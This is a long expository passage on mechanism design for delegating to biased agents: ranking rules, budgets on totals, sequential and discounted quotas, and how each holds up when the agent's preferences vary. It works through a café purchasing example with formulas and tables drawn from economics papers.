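Chakraborty and Harbaugh also prove that ranking approaches full information as the number of independent decisions grows. With a thousand branches, the 300th quietest is almost certain to be close to the 30th percentile of the distribution, so the owner learns nearly everything from its rank. The result requires the decisions to be independent. In their example, a stock analyst's ranking reveals how each company is doing relative to the market but not how the market is doing. If a quarter of the variance in the right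 orders comes from weather that affects every branch alike, the surplus share from ranking can't exceed 75%, however many branches there are. Frankel's theorem still applies, so a principal facing a rich set of types can't get a better guarantee from another rule, but the guarantee is less valuable. If the owner can see the weather, she can adjust the whole list before asking for the ranking.

Advice is also less reliable than a fixed list when the decision-maker already has opinions about individual cases. If an employer expects one student to be excellent, or interviews the students privately, a professor may be tempted to rank a less appreciated student higher so that both get a job. A principal who commits to a list avoids this problem, because the action then depends only on the rank. She also decides how fine the ranking is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor with three students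 and an employer who hires anyone with an expected quality above 0.6. A full ranking gives the students expected qualities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so only one gets a job. If the professor names the top two without ranking them, each has an expected quality of 5/8 and the employer hires both. The professor therefore prefers the vaguer report, while the employer prefers the full ranking.

A comparison can still be informative when the agent's bias is known to differ between cases. Suppose the bias is 0.1 larger at a city branch than at a suburban one. By Chakraborty and Harbaugh's formula, the agent can still credibly tell the owner whether the suburban branch needs at least $255 more than the city branch. With this threshold, the surplus share is 29%, compared with 33% when the biases are equal. A comparison can also be informative when the agent cares more about one branch than the other. If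 the bias is 0.5 at both, this is possible as long as the agent cares less than three times as much about one branch as about the other. At a bias of 1, that limit falls to five thirds.

### When the conditions fail

A ranking rule requires the agent to see every case before the principal acts on any. It therefore works better for ten branches in one week than for one branch over ten weeks, because nobody knows where a given week ranks until the last week is over. The agent could instead cross one amount off the list each week, but increasing differences would no longer guarantee that the agent and the principal agree.

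Frankel shows this with an example of two decisions in which actions 0 and 1 must each be used once. For each decision, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Both sides get 10 from action 0 in state 0 and from action 1 in state 1. In state 1/2, the principal gets 9 from action 0 and the agent gets 9 from action 1. All other combinations give 0. Both payoffs have increasing differences, so if the agent saw both states at once, the two sides would agree on the assignment. But if the first state is 1/2 and the second is still unknown, using action 0 first gives the principal an expected total of 12.3, compared with 6.3 for using action 1 first. For the agent, these totals are reversed. The principal treats 1/2 as lower than an unknown future state, and the agent treats it as higher. Sequential quotas need a stronger condition that rules out such disagreements.

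A different problem arises when one branch matters more than another. Suppose errors at branch A count twice as much as errors at branch B, for both the owner and the agent, and the list is again $833 and $1,167. If the right order is $900 at both branches, the owner prefers to give the larger amount to B, where overspending matters less. An agent with a bias of 0.2 prefers to give it to A, where it most wants to spend more. The swap argument fails because exchanging the two amounts now changes the weighted total.

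Frankel restores agreement by adding a third amount and a coin toss. If the agent ranks A as quieter, A gets the low or the medium amount with equal probability and B gets the high one. If the agent ranks A as busier, A gets the medium or the high amount, again with equal probability, and B gets the low one. A's order has twice the weight of B's, so each of the three amounts counts exactly once in either case. With uniform states, the best amounts are $833, $1,000 and $1,167. The coin toss lowers the surplus share to 22%, compared with 33% for two equally important branches. With N decisions of different importance, the rule generally needs 2N − 1 amounts, and the owner must accept that a lottery will decide some of her orders.

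The rule can do serious harm if the agent doesn't want higher actions in higher states. For example, the purchasing agent might want to rescue struggling branches by sending the largest orders to the quietest ones. The swap argument then works in reverse, and the agent ranks the branches in exactly the wrong order. With ten branches, the owner's surplus share is −245%, so she loses three times as much as an honest ranking would have gained her. She could have ignored the ranking if it were only advice, but she has committed to following it.

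Honest ranking also requires the agent to apply the same preferences to every branch. An agent with a favourite branch may rank it too high even if it wants larger orders at busier branches. If the owner knows which branches the agent favours, she can have it rank those branches separately from the others. Chakraborty and Harbaugh observe that a professor who favours one group of students can still credibly rank the students within each group. With five favoured branches and five others, the owner would use two lists of five amounts instead of one list of ten, and the surplus share would fall from 82% to 67%.

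## Budgets on the total

A ranking shows the owner which branch is busiest but not by how much. The ranking is the same whether the right orders for two branches are $980 and $1,020 or $500 and $1,500. Under a budget, the agent sets every order, and the owner fixes only their total, K. Since the right order at each of her ten branches averages $1,000, she would set K at $10,000, and the agent would have to spend all of it. Frankel compares the rule to a school that lets a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0.

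### Why fixing the total removes the disagreement

The payoff of an agent with bias λ can be expanded as

−(a − θ − λ)² = −(a − θ)² + 2λa − 2λθ − λ².

The first term on the right is the owner's own payoff, and the last two don't depend on the order. Across all the branches, the agent therefore maximises

(the owner's total payoff) + 2λ × (the sum of the orders).

Once the owner fixes the sum, the second part is a constant, and the agent can only maximise the first. This is true whether λ is 0.2, 5 or −5, as long as it is the same at every branch. An agent that shared the owner's preferences but earned a commission on every dollar would have the same kind of utility function, and a fixed budget would stop the commission from affecting its choices.

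The cheapest way to meet a fixed total with squared losses is to make the same error at every branch. With K = N/2 on the scale from 0 to 1, the order at branch i is

aᵢ = θᵢ + 1/2 − θ̄,

where θ̄ is the average state across the branches. If two branches need $700 and $1,300 and the budget is $2,000, each gets exactly the right order. If they need $1,100 and $1,500, they get $800 and $1,200. The difference between them is still right, but both orders are $300 too low.

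The loss at each branch is (1/2 − θ̄)². Its expected value is the variance of an average of N independent states, or 1/(12N), so the surplus share is

1 − 12/(12N) = (N − 1)/N.

With ten branches, the loss is 0.0083 and the surplus share is 90%, compared with 82% for the ranking rule. At a bias of 0.2, the budget does better than the best cap when there are three or more branches, while the ranking rule does so only with five or more. The same formula holds for any distribution of independent states, and the owner needs to know only the average right order to set the budget. If she sets it $1,000 too high, her surplus share falls to 78%.

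A budget can lead to orders that look wrong when viewed individually. If one branch has a festival and the other nine are as quiet as possible, the agent orders $1,900 for the first and $900 for each of the others, although no branch ever needs more than $1,500. If the owner added a $1,500 cap, the agent would have to spend the other $400 at branches that already have $400 too much.

Budgets also work better than rankings when branches differ in importance. Suppose again that errors at branch A count twice as much as errors at branch B. Frankel shows that weighting the total in the same way is enough, so that each dollar spent at A uses up two dollars of the budget. The surplus share is 44%, twice that of the ranking rule with its coin toss.

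If the agent sees all the branches at once, it prefers equal errors to unequal ones as long as its loss depends only on the size and direction of the error and each further dollar of error adds at least as much loss as the last. The loss doesn't have to be quadratic. For example, the agent could mind an empty fridge ten times as much as a full one.

### Orders that arrive one at a time

Unlike a ranking rule, a budget also works for a single branch over ten weeks. Each week the agent compares the remaining budget with what it expects to need, and spreads any shortfall or excess evenly over the current and later orders. With two weeks and a budget of $2,000, it orders $500 plus half the right order in the first week (1/4 + θ₁/2, in units of $2,000) and spends the rest in the second. If the right order in the first week is $1,500, it orders $1,250, which leaves $750 for the second.

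The expected loss per order in Frankel's example is 1/16 with two weeks, a surplus share of 25%. With three weeks the share is 38.9%. The general formula is

1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N,

because a surprise with k orders left, including the current one, adds an expected loss of (1/12)/k. Early surprises are cheap, since the agent has many later orders over which to spread them. At N = 10 the surplus share is 71%.

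| Orders | Ranking rule | Budget, all cases visible | Budget, one case at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 54% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 71% |
| 20 | 90% | 95% | 82% |

The typical error is $29 in the first of the ten weeks and $359 in the last, when the agent has to spend whatever is left. The last order is worse than the fixed order of $1,000, which is typically off by $289. An owner with one branch would do better with a longer budget than a weekly one, but the final week would still be a problem.

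Quadratic losses matter more here than when the agent sees every branch at once. An agent with such losses plans for the average future week. One that particularly fears an empty fridge would hold money back in case a later week is busy, which the owner wouldn't want. Frankel also assumes that the agent and the owner have the same expectations about future weeks, although better forecasts by the agent would do no harm.

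### Why the possible biases must have no upper limit

The further claim that no other rule gives a better guarantee than a budget requires that there be no upper limit on the size of the biases the owner considers possible. Frankel's argument is similar to the one he uses for ranking rules. If a rule lets the agent influence the total, then as λ grows, the term 2λ × (the sum of the orders) outweighs everything else, until the agent aims for the same extreme total whatever the states are. The owner then does no better than if she had fixed that total herself, and she could have fixed a more suitable one.

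She may be able to do better if she can rule out large biases. For a single order, a budget has a surplus share of 0%, while the floor of $700 and cap of $1,300 guarantee her about 65% if the bias is at most 0.2 in either direction. With two branches, the budget gives her 50%, so separate limits still have the better guarantee.

Knowing the direction of the bias can also help. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, finds that if the biases are constant, a ceiling on the weighted average of the actions may be exactly optimal. Unlike an exact total, a ceiling lets the agent spend less. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, gives the conditions as quadratic payoffs and independent, identically distributed normal states. For the ten branches and a known bias of 0.2, the best ceiling is roughly $10,040 and raises the surplus share by less than one percentage point.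 An owner with many similar decisions therefore loses little by requiring an exact total, which also protects her against an agent that orders too little.

The budget does better than the ranking rule for a similar reason. If the owner knows that the bias is constant, the agent could misuse only the total, so she doesn't need to fix every amount as well.

### A taste for moderate or extreme orders

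That knowledge has to be right. Suppose the agent's ideal order is sθ + c, where s measures how strongly it responds to the state and c is a constant. With s below 1, it treats every branch as closer to average than it is, and with s above 1, it exaggerates the differences. Under a budget of N/2 it orders 1/2 + s(θᵢ − θ̄). The value of c still makes no difference, but the surplus share becomes

((N − 1)/N) × (1 − (s − 1)²).

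With ten branches, the surplus share is still 86% if the agent overreacts slightly (s = 1.2), but it falls to 58% at s = 0.4. An agent with s = 0 orders $1,000 for every branch and gives the owner no surplus. The ranking rule has a surplus share of 82% whenever s is positive, so with ten branches it is better than a budget once the agent's response is more than about 30% too strong or too weak.

Frankel's remedy is to fix the sum of the squared orders as well as the sum of the orders, which he calls a two-moment mechanism. The agent's payoff from an order is now

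−(a − sθ − c)² = 2sθa + 2ca − a² − (sθ + c)².

The last term doesn't depend on the order. Fixing the sum of a and the sum of a² keeps the second and third terms constant when summed over the branches, which leaves 2s times the sum of θa. Any agent with a positive s wants to make the sum of θa as large as possible, and so does the owner, for whom s = 1 and c = 0. Frankel proves that no rule has a better guarantee if the owner must allow for agents that care more and more about the total and respond less and less to the states.

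For the ten branches, the owner would require orders that average $1,000 with a standard deviation of about $270. The surplus share is then about 88%, which is between the shares under the ranking rule and the budget. It is slightly lower than under the budget because the agent must spread its orders by the same amount every week, even when the branches are unusually similar or unusually different. With only two branches, the two sums determine both amounts, so the rule is the same as a ranking.

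This would be an odd instruction to give an employee, but software could follow it easily. Its small cost makes it attractive to an owner who trusts her agent to want larger orders at busier branches, but not to adjust them by the right amount. If s is negative, the agent reverses the orders, as it would under a ranking rule.

### Spending accounts inside firms

Companies rarely know in advance how many decisions a budget will have to cover. In *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, Malenko (2018) studies a division manager who receives investment projects at random times, with no final date. Only the manager sees when a project arrives and how good it is. She gets a known private benefit from every dollar invested, whatever the project's quality, and she is less patient than headquarters. Each further dollar put into a project earns less than the one before. Headquarters can't observe the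 results, but it can pay for an audit that reveals a project's quality.

Under the best rule, the manager has a spending account that headquarters tops up over time. She can spend it as she likes on small projects. If she says a project deserves an investment above a set threshold, headquarters audits the project. If the audit confirms her claim, headquarters pays for the whole project without drawing on the account. If it doesn't, she loses the entire balance.

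The account works much like Frankel's budget, because each dollar the manager spends now is a dollar she can't spend later. Headquarters sets the rate at which the balance grows so that she loses nothing by waiting, despite her impatience. She is then indifferent to how the money is spread over time, so she is willing to choose the way headquarters prefers. This is a weaker incentive than in Frankel's model, where the agent itself wants the right orders once the total is fixed. A manager with even a slight preference for one kind of project could act on it without losing anything.

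Headquarters audits large projects even when the account could cover them, because an audit costs the same for any project, while a large withdrawal leaves the manager short of money for good projects later. In the café, the agent would pay for weekly stock from the account but take the purchase of a new oven to the owner. Since the account has no closing date, the agent also never reaches a last week in which it has to spend the remainder. In an extension where headquarters can observe project values, Malenko finds that how fast the account is replenished should depend on the manager's past performance.

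### Personal budgets by category

People also divide their spending into budgets for clothes, food or entertainment. Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, explains this as a way to control a tendency to save too little. Unlike Frankel's budget, these are upper limits. As in the savings model of Amador and colleagues, an earlier self sets limits for a later self that undervalues saving by a known factor β. But here there are several goods, and the earlier self doesn't know which it will want most. The two selves agree on how to divide any given amount of spending between the goods.

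In one of Galperti's examples, Ann shops for clothes with one friend and tries new restaurants with another. Suppose she has $1,000 and that, in a week with the first friend, her earlier self would want $444 for clothes, $111 for restaurants and $444 for savings. In a week with both friends, it would want to save only $333, so she sets that as her minimum. With logarithmic utility and β = 0.9, her later self saves $419 in the clothes week, which is less than her earlier self wanted but well above the minimum. A $444 limit on clothes raises her savings to $435. It also raises her restaurant spending by about $5, but for her earlier self the extra saving outweighs this small distortion.

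At β = 0.3, her later self would save only the minimum in the clothes week, so the limit on clothes adds nothing to her savings and moves about $89 from clothes to restaurants, where she values it less. Galperti proves that when the goods are good enough substitutes, every optimal plan includes category budgets if the bias is weak enough, and only a savings minimum if it is strong enough. In some cases with a weak bias, the category budgets make the savings minimum unnecessary. If Ann knew in advance how she would value clothes against restaurants, a savings minimum alone would usually be best.

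The theory accounts for some otherwise puzzling habits. Galperti cites findings by Heath and Soll that people set budgets even for unobjectionable goods, such as sports tickets and blue jeans, and often make them too strict. In a survey by Antonides and colleagues, people with a short-term outlook were less likely to use budgets than people with a long-term one, as the model predicts. The survey didn't measure how strict the budgets were. The proofs compare only plans made up of category limits and a savings minimum, and they assume that Ann keeps to the plan she chooses.

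In Galperti's earlier version of the model, society sets spending limits for a government that spends too much overall but has no favourite public service. Limits on individual services can help when the government's bias is weak, even though society and the government agree on how to divide any given total. A principal facing a strongly biased agent may do best with a single limit on the total, so a long list of detailed spending rules is poor evidence of a serious conflict of interest.

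## Sequential quotas

An owner with a single branch can't use a ranking rule, because most of the weeks haven't happened yet. She can instead use a sequential quota, which gives the agent a list of amounts to cross off one at a time. For three weeks, the list might be $805, $1,000 and $1,195. If the first week is average, the agent orders $1,000. In the second week it decides whether to use the $1,195 or save it, and in the third it orders whatever is left.

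*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) mentions a similar limit in American welfare law. A family can collect cash assistance under the main federal programme for at most 60 months over its lifetime. If it claims in a month when it could have managed without help, it has one fewer month left for an emergency.

### Finding the best list

With two weeks, the agent only has a choice in the first. It can use the smaller amount b₁ now and the larger amount b₂ later, or the other way round. It knows θ₁ but not θ₂, which averages 1/2. If its losses are quadratic, using the smaller amount first saves it an average of

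2(b₂ − b₁)(1/2 − θ₁).

This is the formula for what an honest ranking saves, with the unknown state replaced by its average. The bias λ drops out again, so every agent with a constant bias, like the owner, uses the smaller amount first when the right order is below $1,000.

The best value for each amount is the average state in the weeks when the agent uses it. Half the time, the agent uses the smaller amount in the first week, when the state is below 1/2 and averages 1/4. The other half of the time, it uses the smaller amount in the second week, when the state can take any value and averages 1/2. The smaller amount is therefore the average of 1/4 and 1/2, which is 3/8, or $875. By symmetry, the larger amount is 5/8, or $1,125.

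The expected loss per order is the variance of the state minus the variance of the amounts, 1/12 − 1/64 ≈ 0.068, and the surplus share is 12/64, or 18.75%. The typical error rises from $191 in the first week to $315 in the second. As with a budget, the last order is worse than the fixed order.

The cutoffs for three weeks come from the solution for two. After the first of three orders, the agent will have two amounts left, and it will use the lower one at an average state of 3/8 and the higher one at 5/8. In the first week, it therefore uses the lowest amount if the state is below 3/8, the highest if it is above 5/8, and the middle one otherwise. Frankel calculates that the best list is about 0.305, 0.5 and 0.695, which correspond to the dollar amounts above, with a surplus share of 30.5%. Extending the calculation to ten weeks gives a list from $639 to $1,361 and a surplus share of 62%.

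| Orders | Ranking rule, all cases visible | Sequential quota | Budget, one case at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 54% |
| 10 | 82% | 62% | 71% |

The quota does worse than the ranking rule because the agent doesn't know what comes next. The gap is about 15 percentage points for two orders and about 20 for ten. Not knowing also makes the best list of amounts narrower. With two weeks, the owner would lose another two points by using the ranking rule's amounts, $833 and $1,167, because the agent can't reliably match them to the quieter and busier week.

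At a bias of 0.2, a quota needs twelve weeks to beat the best cap, so an owner who knows the bias and is planning for only a few weeks should use the cap. She should prefer the quota to a budget if she doubts that the agent responds correctly to busy weeks. With ten orders, the quota beats a budget once the agent's response is more than about 35% too strong or too weak. The exact list matters less in the long run. Frankel proves that the surplus share approaches 100% as the number of independent decisions grows, even if the owner just lists each amount as often as she expects to need it.

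These shares apply when the owner learns nothing about the states along the way. If she could see the spoiled milk at the end of each week, she might improve on a fixed list by adjusting the remaining amounts.

### Using an amount now or saving it

Increasing differences are enough for an honest ranking but not for a sequential quota. In Frankel's example of two decisions, the principal and the agent ranked the known states the same way, but they disagreed about whether to use an action in the middle state or save it for the second decision, whose state was still unknown.

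Quadratic losses prevent this because they make the advantage of a larger action over a smaller one a straight-line function of the state. The average of such a function is its value at the average state, so an unknown week is worth exactly as much as a week with the average right order. Everyone with quadratic losses therefore decides whether to save an amount by comparing the current state with the average of the future states.

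Frankel's version of this condition allows more than a constant bias. The agent's loss can be (c(a) − θ)², where c is any function that never decreases as the action a increases. The agent's ideal order can then rise with the state in almost any pattern, such as flat for most of the range and steep at the end, and the agent would still use the list as the owner wants. If the set of possible agents includes all such preferences, a sequential quota is max-min optimal by the same general theorem that supports ranking rules.

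Violating the condition doesn't always hurt the owner much. Suppose the agent shares the owner's ideal orders but weights a shortage ten times as heavily as an excess of the same size. With two weeks and the list of $875 and $1,125, it saves the larger amount to avoid a shortage in the second week, unless the first week's ideal order is above about $1,115. The owner would set that threshold at $1,000. Her surplus share falls by only two percentage points, because she cares little which amount comes first when the first week's ideal order is close to average.

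Agreement is also guaranteed, even if losses aren't quadratic, when the agent's payoff from each decision is the principal's payoff plus some function of the action alone. Frankel calls this altruism with private costs. The agent might dislike large orders because they take longer to unload, or prefer round numbers. A quota fixes how often the agent takes each action, so the total of these private costs is the same however the agent uses the list, and it can raise its own payoff only by raising the principal's. It doesn't matter how strongly the owner wants to avoid an empty fridge, as long as the agent wants to avoid it equally. The best rule in this case may require lotteries over actions instead of a simple list.

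### Linking many decisions

Economists had studied quotas as a substitute for payments before Frankel. The best-known result is in Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), which considers a group of people facing many independent copies of the same problem. Each person knows their own preferences in every copy and reports them, but must report each preference as often as it was expected to occur. Someone expected to feel strongly about one issue in ten, for example, can claim to feel strongly about only one in ten. The rule then chooses the outcome for each problem that would be desired if the reports were true.

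The theorem concerns efficient outcomes, where no other plan would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. As the number of problems grows, the frequency of wrong decisions approaches zero. People still have to lie about some problems when their actual preferences don't match the expected frequencies, but they have no reason to lie about the rest.

Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, correct one step of this argument. The original theorem stated that there is an equilibrium in which people lie only as often as the quota forces them to. They give a counterexample with a single agent and three decisions. Set in a clinic, it is a doctor who must prescribe drugs A, B and C once each to three patients, two of whom need A and one of whom needs B. She could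 make only one wrong prescription by giving C to one of the patients who need A. But if C is dangerous for that patient, she may prefer to give them B and give C to the patient who needs B, which makes two prescriptions wrong.

Ball and colleagues prove a limit on this chain of errors. With m possible types of preference, the number of lies is at most m − 1 times the number that the quota makes unavoidable. With three drugs, the doctor makes at most twice as many wrong prescriptions as the quota makes unavoidable. The unavoidable share of wrong prescriptions approaches zero as the number of patients grows, so twice that share does too, and the theorem holds with the looser bound.

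This theory assumes that the agent's bias doesn't change. The doctor may favour one drug over the others by any amount, but she must favour it equally for every patient, so her payoff from giving drug B to someone who needs A has to be the same whoever the patient is. The drug she wants to give can still vary from patient to patient, and that is the information the quota is meant to extract.

### How many errors a quota causes

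Ball and Kattwinkel calculate how many errors to expect when the number of decisions is finite, where a result about infinitely many decisions is little help. If a doctor has to divide 200 patients between three drugs according to a quota that reflects the population, on average at most 10% of them get the wrong drug.

This number comes from the corrected bound. The worst case is when each drug is right for a third of the population. The share of the doctor's patients who need a given drug then varies around one third with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. Half the sum of the three standard deviations is 5%, so the quota forces at most 5% of prescriptions to be wrong on average. The chains of further errors can at most double this, to 10%. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it to 5% would take 800 patients.

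Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no other rule without payments has a better error guarantee. They also show that such rules can work only if the plan that assigns the right drug to each type of patient is cyclically monotone, which means that the doctor could never gain by passing the right drugs around a circle of patients so that each gets the next one's. If she could gain this way, no rule, even one with payments, would make her follow the plan as the number of patients grows. The purchasing agent that wants to rescue struggling branches by sending them the largest orders fails this test under a quota.

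Errors also arise when a quota is based on the wrong population. Frankel assumes that the principal knows the distribution of states exactly, but a regulator who limits opioid prescriptions has only an estimate of how many patients need them. Ball and Kattwinkel find that if a doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one of three drugs by one percentage point, less than 2% of patients get the wrong drug.

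Suppose each of the café's ten branches needs $1,400 if there is a festival nearby and $800 otherwise, and the agent wants to order $400 more than each branch needs. If the owner only restricts orders to those two amounts, the agent will order $1,400 for every branch, because it wants $1,200 even for an ordinary one. She therefore also fixes the number of $1,400 orders. The agent sees all the branches at once and gives the large orders to the festival branches first. If she allows four large orders and six branches have festivals, two festival branches get $800. If only three have festivals, one ordinary branch gets $1,400. The number of wrong orders is always the difference between the quota and the number of festival branches.

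Now suppose each branch has a festival with probability 50%, but the owner believes it is 40%.

| Branches | Wrong orders, correct quota of 50% | Wrong orders, mistaken quota of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 10.0% |

With ten branches, chance causes most errors, and the owner's mistake adds only 2.5 percentage points. Her mistake causes almost all the errors when there are a thousand branches. A rough guess is therefore reasonable for a short list, but a long one justifies more effort on the estimate.

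She won't discover the mistake by looking at the orders, because they match the quota whether or not the quota is right. If she asks the agent for the correct share of festivals, she brings back the original problem, since the agent would like more large orders whatever the true share is. She has to get the estimate from another source, such as a local events calendar.

### Quotas without a final date

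A list of ten amounts runs out after ten weeks, but many agents work indefinitely. Later decisions may also matter less to both sides than earlier ones. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) adapts the quota to this case by fixing the expected number of times the agent takes each action, with later uses counting for less.

Suppose each week counts for 10% less than the week before. The total weight of all weeks is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the owner might allow large orders to use 5 of that. A large order uses 1 if the agent makes it today but only 0.35 if it waits ten weeks. After six large orders in a row, the agent has used 4.69, and large orders can use only about 6% of the remaining weight. If each week counts for just 1% less than the last, the total weight is 100 and the allowance for large orders is 50. The same six orders use 5.85, and large orders can still use about 47% of the remaining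 weight. A discounted quota works best when decisions are frequent and none of them matters much by itself.

Menus of such quotas are optimal in a model where the principal can use payments, the states in different periods are independent, and the agent cares about which actions it takes but not about the states. The principal doesn't know how burdensome the agent finds each action, and Frankel notes that this uncertainty stops the principal from using more flexible contracts. How burdensome each action is must not vary over time, or the agent would have a reason to take an action in the weeks when it is easiest rather than when it is needed.

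Independence between periods matters too. In the café, a busy week in August will probably be followed by another. Guo and Hörner study an individual who repeatedly asks for a good, and whose need for it is either high or low and tends to persist. Ball and Kattwinkel report that a discounted quota no longer gives the highest welfare in this case. As with ranking, Frankel's guarantee for finite lists still holds but brings less benefit. If two weeks are always equally busy, it makes no difference which of two amounts the agent uses first, and the best quota is $1,000 twice.

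### Advisers who choose the evidence

So far the agent has had the relevant facts, and the only issue was how it used them. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) studies an adviser who also decides what evidence to produce. In its example, a chief executive wants to cut staff and asks a division manager to design a system for evaluating employees. The manager cares about the firm's value, but also about the size of his division. He may want a large team for the status or a small one that is easier to run. The executive doesn't know which size the manager prefers or which evaluation systems he could set up.

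If she knew both, she could threaten to do whatever the manager likes least unless he chose the best available system. Bergemann and colleagues call this rule "shoot-the-agent". It fails badly if that system isn't actually available to him, because she then punishes him whatever he chooses.

The executive could also promise nothing and make the best decision on the evidence she receives. Suppose that half the employees are productive, that each correct decision to keep or dismiss someone is worth 1 to her and each wrong one 0, and that without evidence she would dismiss everyone. A manager who strongly prefers a small division will then choose an evaluation that reveals nothing. The executive's average payoff per decision is 0.5, although the manager could have set up an evaluation that raised it to 1.

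Under a quota, she commits to dismissing half the staff whatever the evaluations show. The manager can no longer influence the size of the division, so he chooses the evaluation that makes the best use of the quota. She may still regret the number she chose. Her regret is the gap between the payoff she could have had and the one she gets, and it is largest when the evaluation identifies 29% of the staff as productive and can't distinguish between the rest. Without a quota, she would keep only those 29% and have an average payoff of 0.79. The quota makes her keep another 21% at random, which reduces her payoff to 0.71. Her regret is at most 0.09, compared with 0.5 if she follows the evidence.

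Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule, even if the executive can ask the manager about his preferences and the evaluations available to him. She therefore can't do better by accepting a little manipulation in exchange for more flexible decisions. A quota is also best if she maximises her worst-case payoff or the worst-case ratio of her payoff to what she could have had, although the right quota may differ. With only two actions, the quota that minimises regret makes the worst possible regret from dismissing too many people equal to the worst possible regret from dismissing too few.

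The proof assumes that the manager's payoff equals the executive's payoff plus a term that depends only on the action, as in Frankel's altruism with private costs. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this assumption may fit an AI system whose training rewarded a style of output regardless of the facts. It wouldn't fit a system that favours that style more on some questions than on others.

A quota is still the best rule if the adviser's bias can depend on the state in any way, but the executive has to set it as if the adviser had only the least informative evidence she considers possible. If she thinks the adviser might have no evidence at all, the quota assigns the same action to everyone, so the adviser is of no use to her.

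## What each constraint loses when preferences change between decisions

Budgets, rankings and quotas all rely on the agent applying the same preferences to every decision. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent favours a city branch over a suburban one. The right orders are $900 for the city and $1,100 for the suburb, but with full discretion the agent would order $1,100 for the city and $900 for the suburb. Those orders also total $2,000, so a $2,000 budget would not change them.

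### Budgets

Let λᵢ be the bias at branch i, and let τ² be the variance of the bias from branch to branch. The variance of the states is σ², which is 1/12 in the café. With the total fixed at N/2, the agent misses its own ideal order by the same amount at every branch:

aᵢ = θᵢ + λᵢ + (1/2 − θ̄ − λ̄),

where θ̄ and λ̄ are averages across the branches. The error from the owner's point of view is

aᵢ − θᵢ = (λᵢ − λ̄) + (1/2 − θ̄).

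The first part adds up to zero across the branches, so the cross term disappears when the errors are squared and averaged. If the biases are independent draws, the first part contributes ((N − 1)/N)τ² on average and the second contributes σ²/N. The expected loss per order is therefore

((N − 1)/N)τ² + σ²/N,

and the surplus share is

((N − 1)/N)(1 − τ²/σ²).

The budget removes the average bias, as it does when the bias is constant, but leaves almost all of the variation. A longer budget increases the loss if τ² is greater than σ², because the weight on τ² increases with N. Once τ exceeds σ, which is $289 in the café, the owner would do better to ignore the agent and order $1,000 for every branch.

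An agent may have a bias of 0.2 at all ten branches, or a bias at each branch that is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Full discretion loses 0.040 in both cases, because only the size of the bias matters there. Under a budget, the loss is 0.008 with the constant bias and 0.044 with the changing one, so in the second case the owner would be better off with no limit. An interval from $700 to $1,300 loses 0.029 in both cases.

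The same formula explains why budgets do badly with an agent that overreacts or underreacts to busy weeks. If the agent's ideal order is sθ + c, the gap between that and the right order has variance (s − 1)²σ² across branches. Substituting this for τ² gives the surplus share from the fixed-preference case. A budget performs the same whether the gap varies because the agent responds wrongly to the states or because it likes some branches more than others.

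### Rankings

An agent with quadratic losses gives the larger amounts on a list to the branches with higher θᵢ + λᵢ, so it may rank a favourite above a busier branch. But the list still limits how far apart the orders can be.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a large number of branches, with states and biases that are normally distributed and independent of each other. The agent's ideal orders then have a variance of σ² + τ². Their correlation with the right orders is

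ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²).

Suppose the owner uses the list that would be best for a constant bias. A branch that the agent ranks z standard deviations above average receives an order σz above average. The orders have the same variance as the states, σ², and a correlation of ρ with them. The loss is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − σ/√(σ² + τ²)).

If the owner knows how much the bias varies, she can move the amounts closer together. The best amount for each place is the average state of the branches that will occupy it, which is now only ρσz above average. The loss falls to

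(1 − ρ²)σ² = σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²).

This is always less than σ², so a list adjusted for drift is always better than no delegation under these assumptions. The original list is better only while τ is below about 1.7σ.

| Spread of the bias relative to the states (τ/σ) | Budget | Original list | Adjusted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 41% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −125% | 11% | 31% |
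| 2 | −300% | −11% | 20% |

A list adjusted for drift with τ = σ is about 29% narrower than the original. If the owner uses the narrower list and the agent's bias turns out to be constant, she loses nine percentage points of surplus, the same as she would have lost by using the original list with the drifting agent.

She also can't separate the state from the bias, however many decisions she links. A ranking reflects θᵢ + λᵢ, so she can only discount it, as a reader discounts reviews by a critic with erratic tastes.

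### Ten branches

The next table uses the café's ten branches again, with uniform states. Each entry shows the expected loss, with the surplus share in brackets. Where the table lists two biases, each branch is equally likely to have either one. The ranking rule uses the original list of amounts from $591 to $1,409.

| Bias at each branch | Full discretion | Interval, $700 to $1,300 | Ranking rule | Budget |
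|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 (52%) | 0.029 (65%) | 0.015 (82%) | 0.008 (90%) |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.050 (40%) | 0.034 (59%) | 0.022 (73%) | 0.017 (79%) |
| +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.040 (52%) | 0.029 (65%) | 0.039 (53%) | 0.044 (47%) |
| +0.4 or −0.4 | 0.160 (−92%) | 0.088 (−6%) | 0.076 (9%) | 0.152 (−83%) |

A budget can still work well if the agent's bias changes slightly between decisions. If the agent over-orders by $100 at some branches and $300 at others, a budget is still the best of the four rules, because most of the bias is common to all the branches. If the bias averages zero, a budget has no common bias to remove, and it prevents the agent from ordering more in total when many branches are busy.

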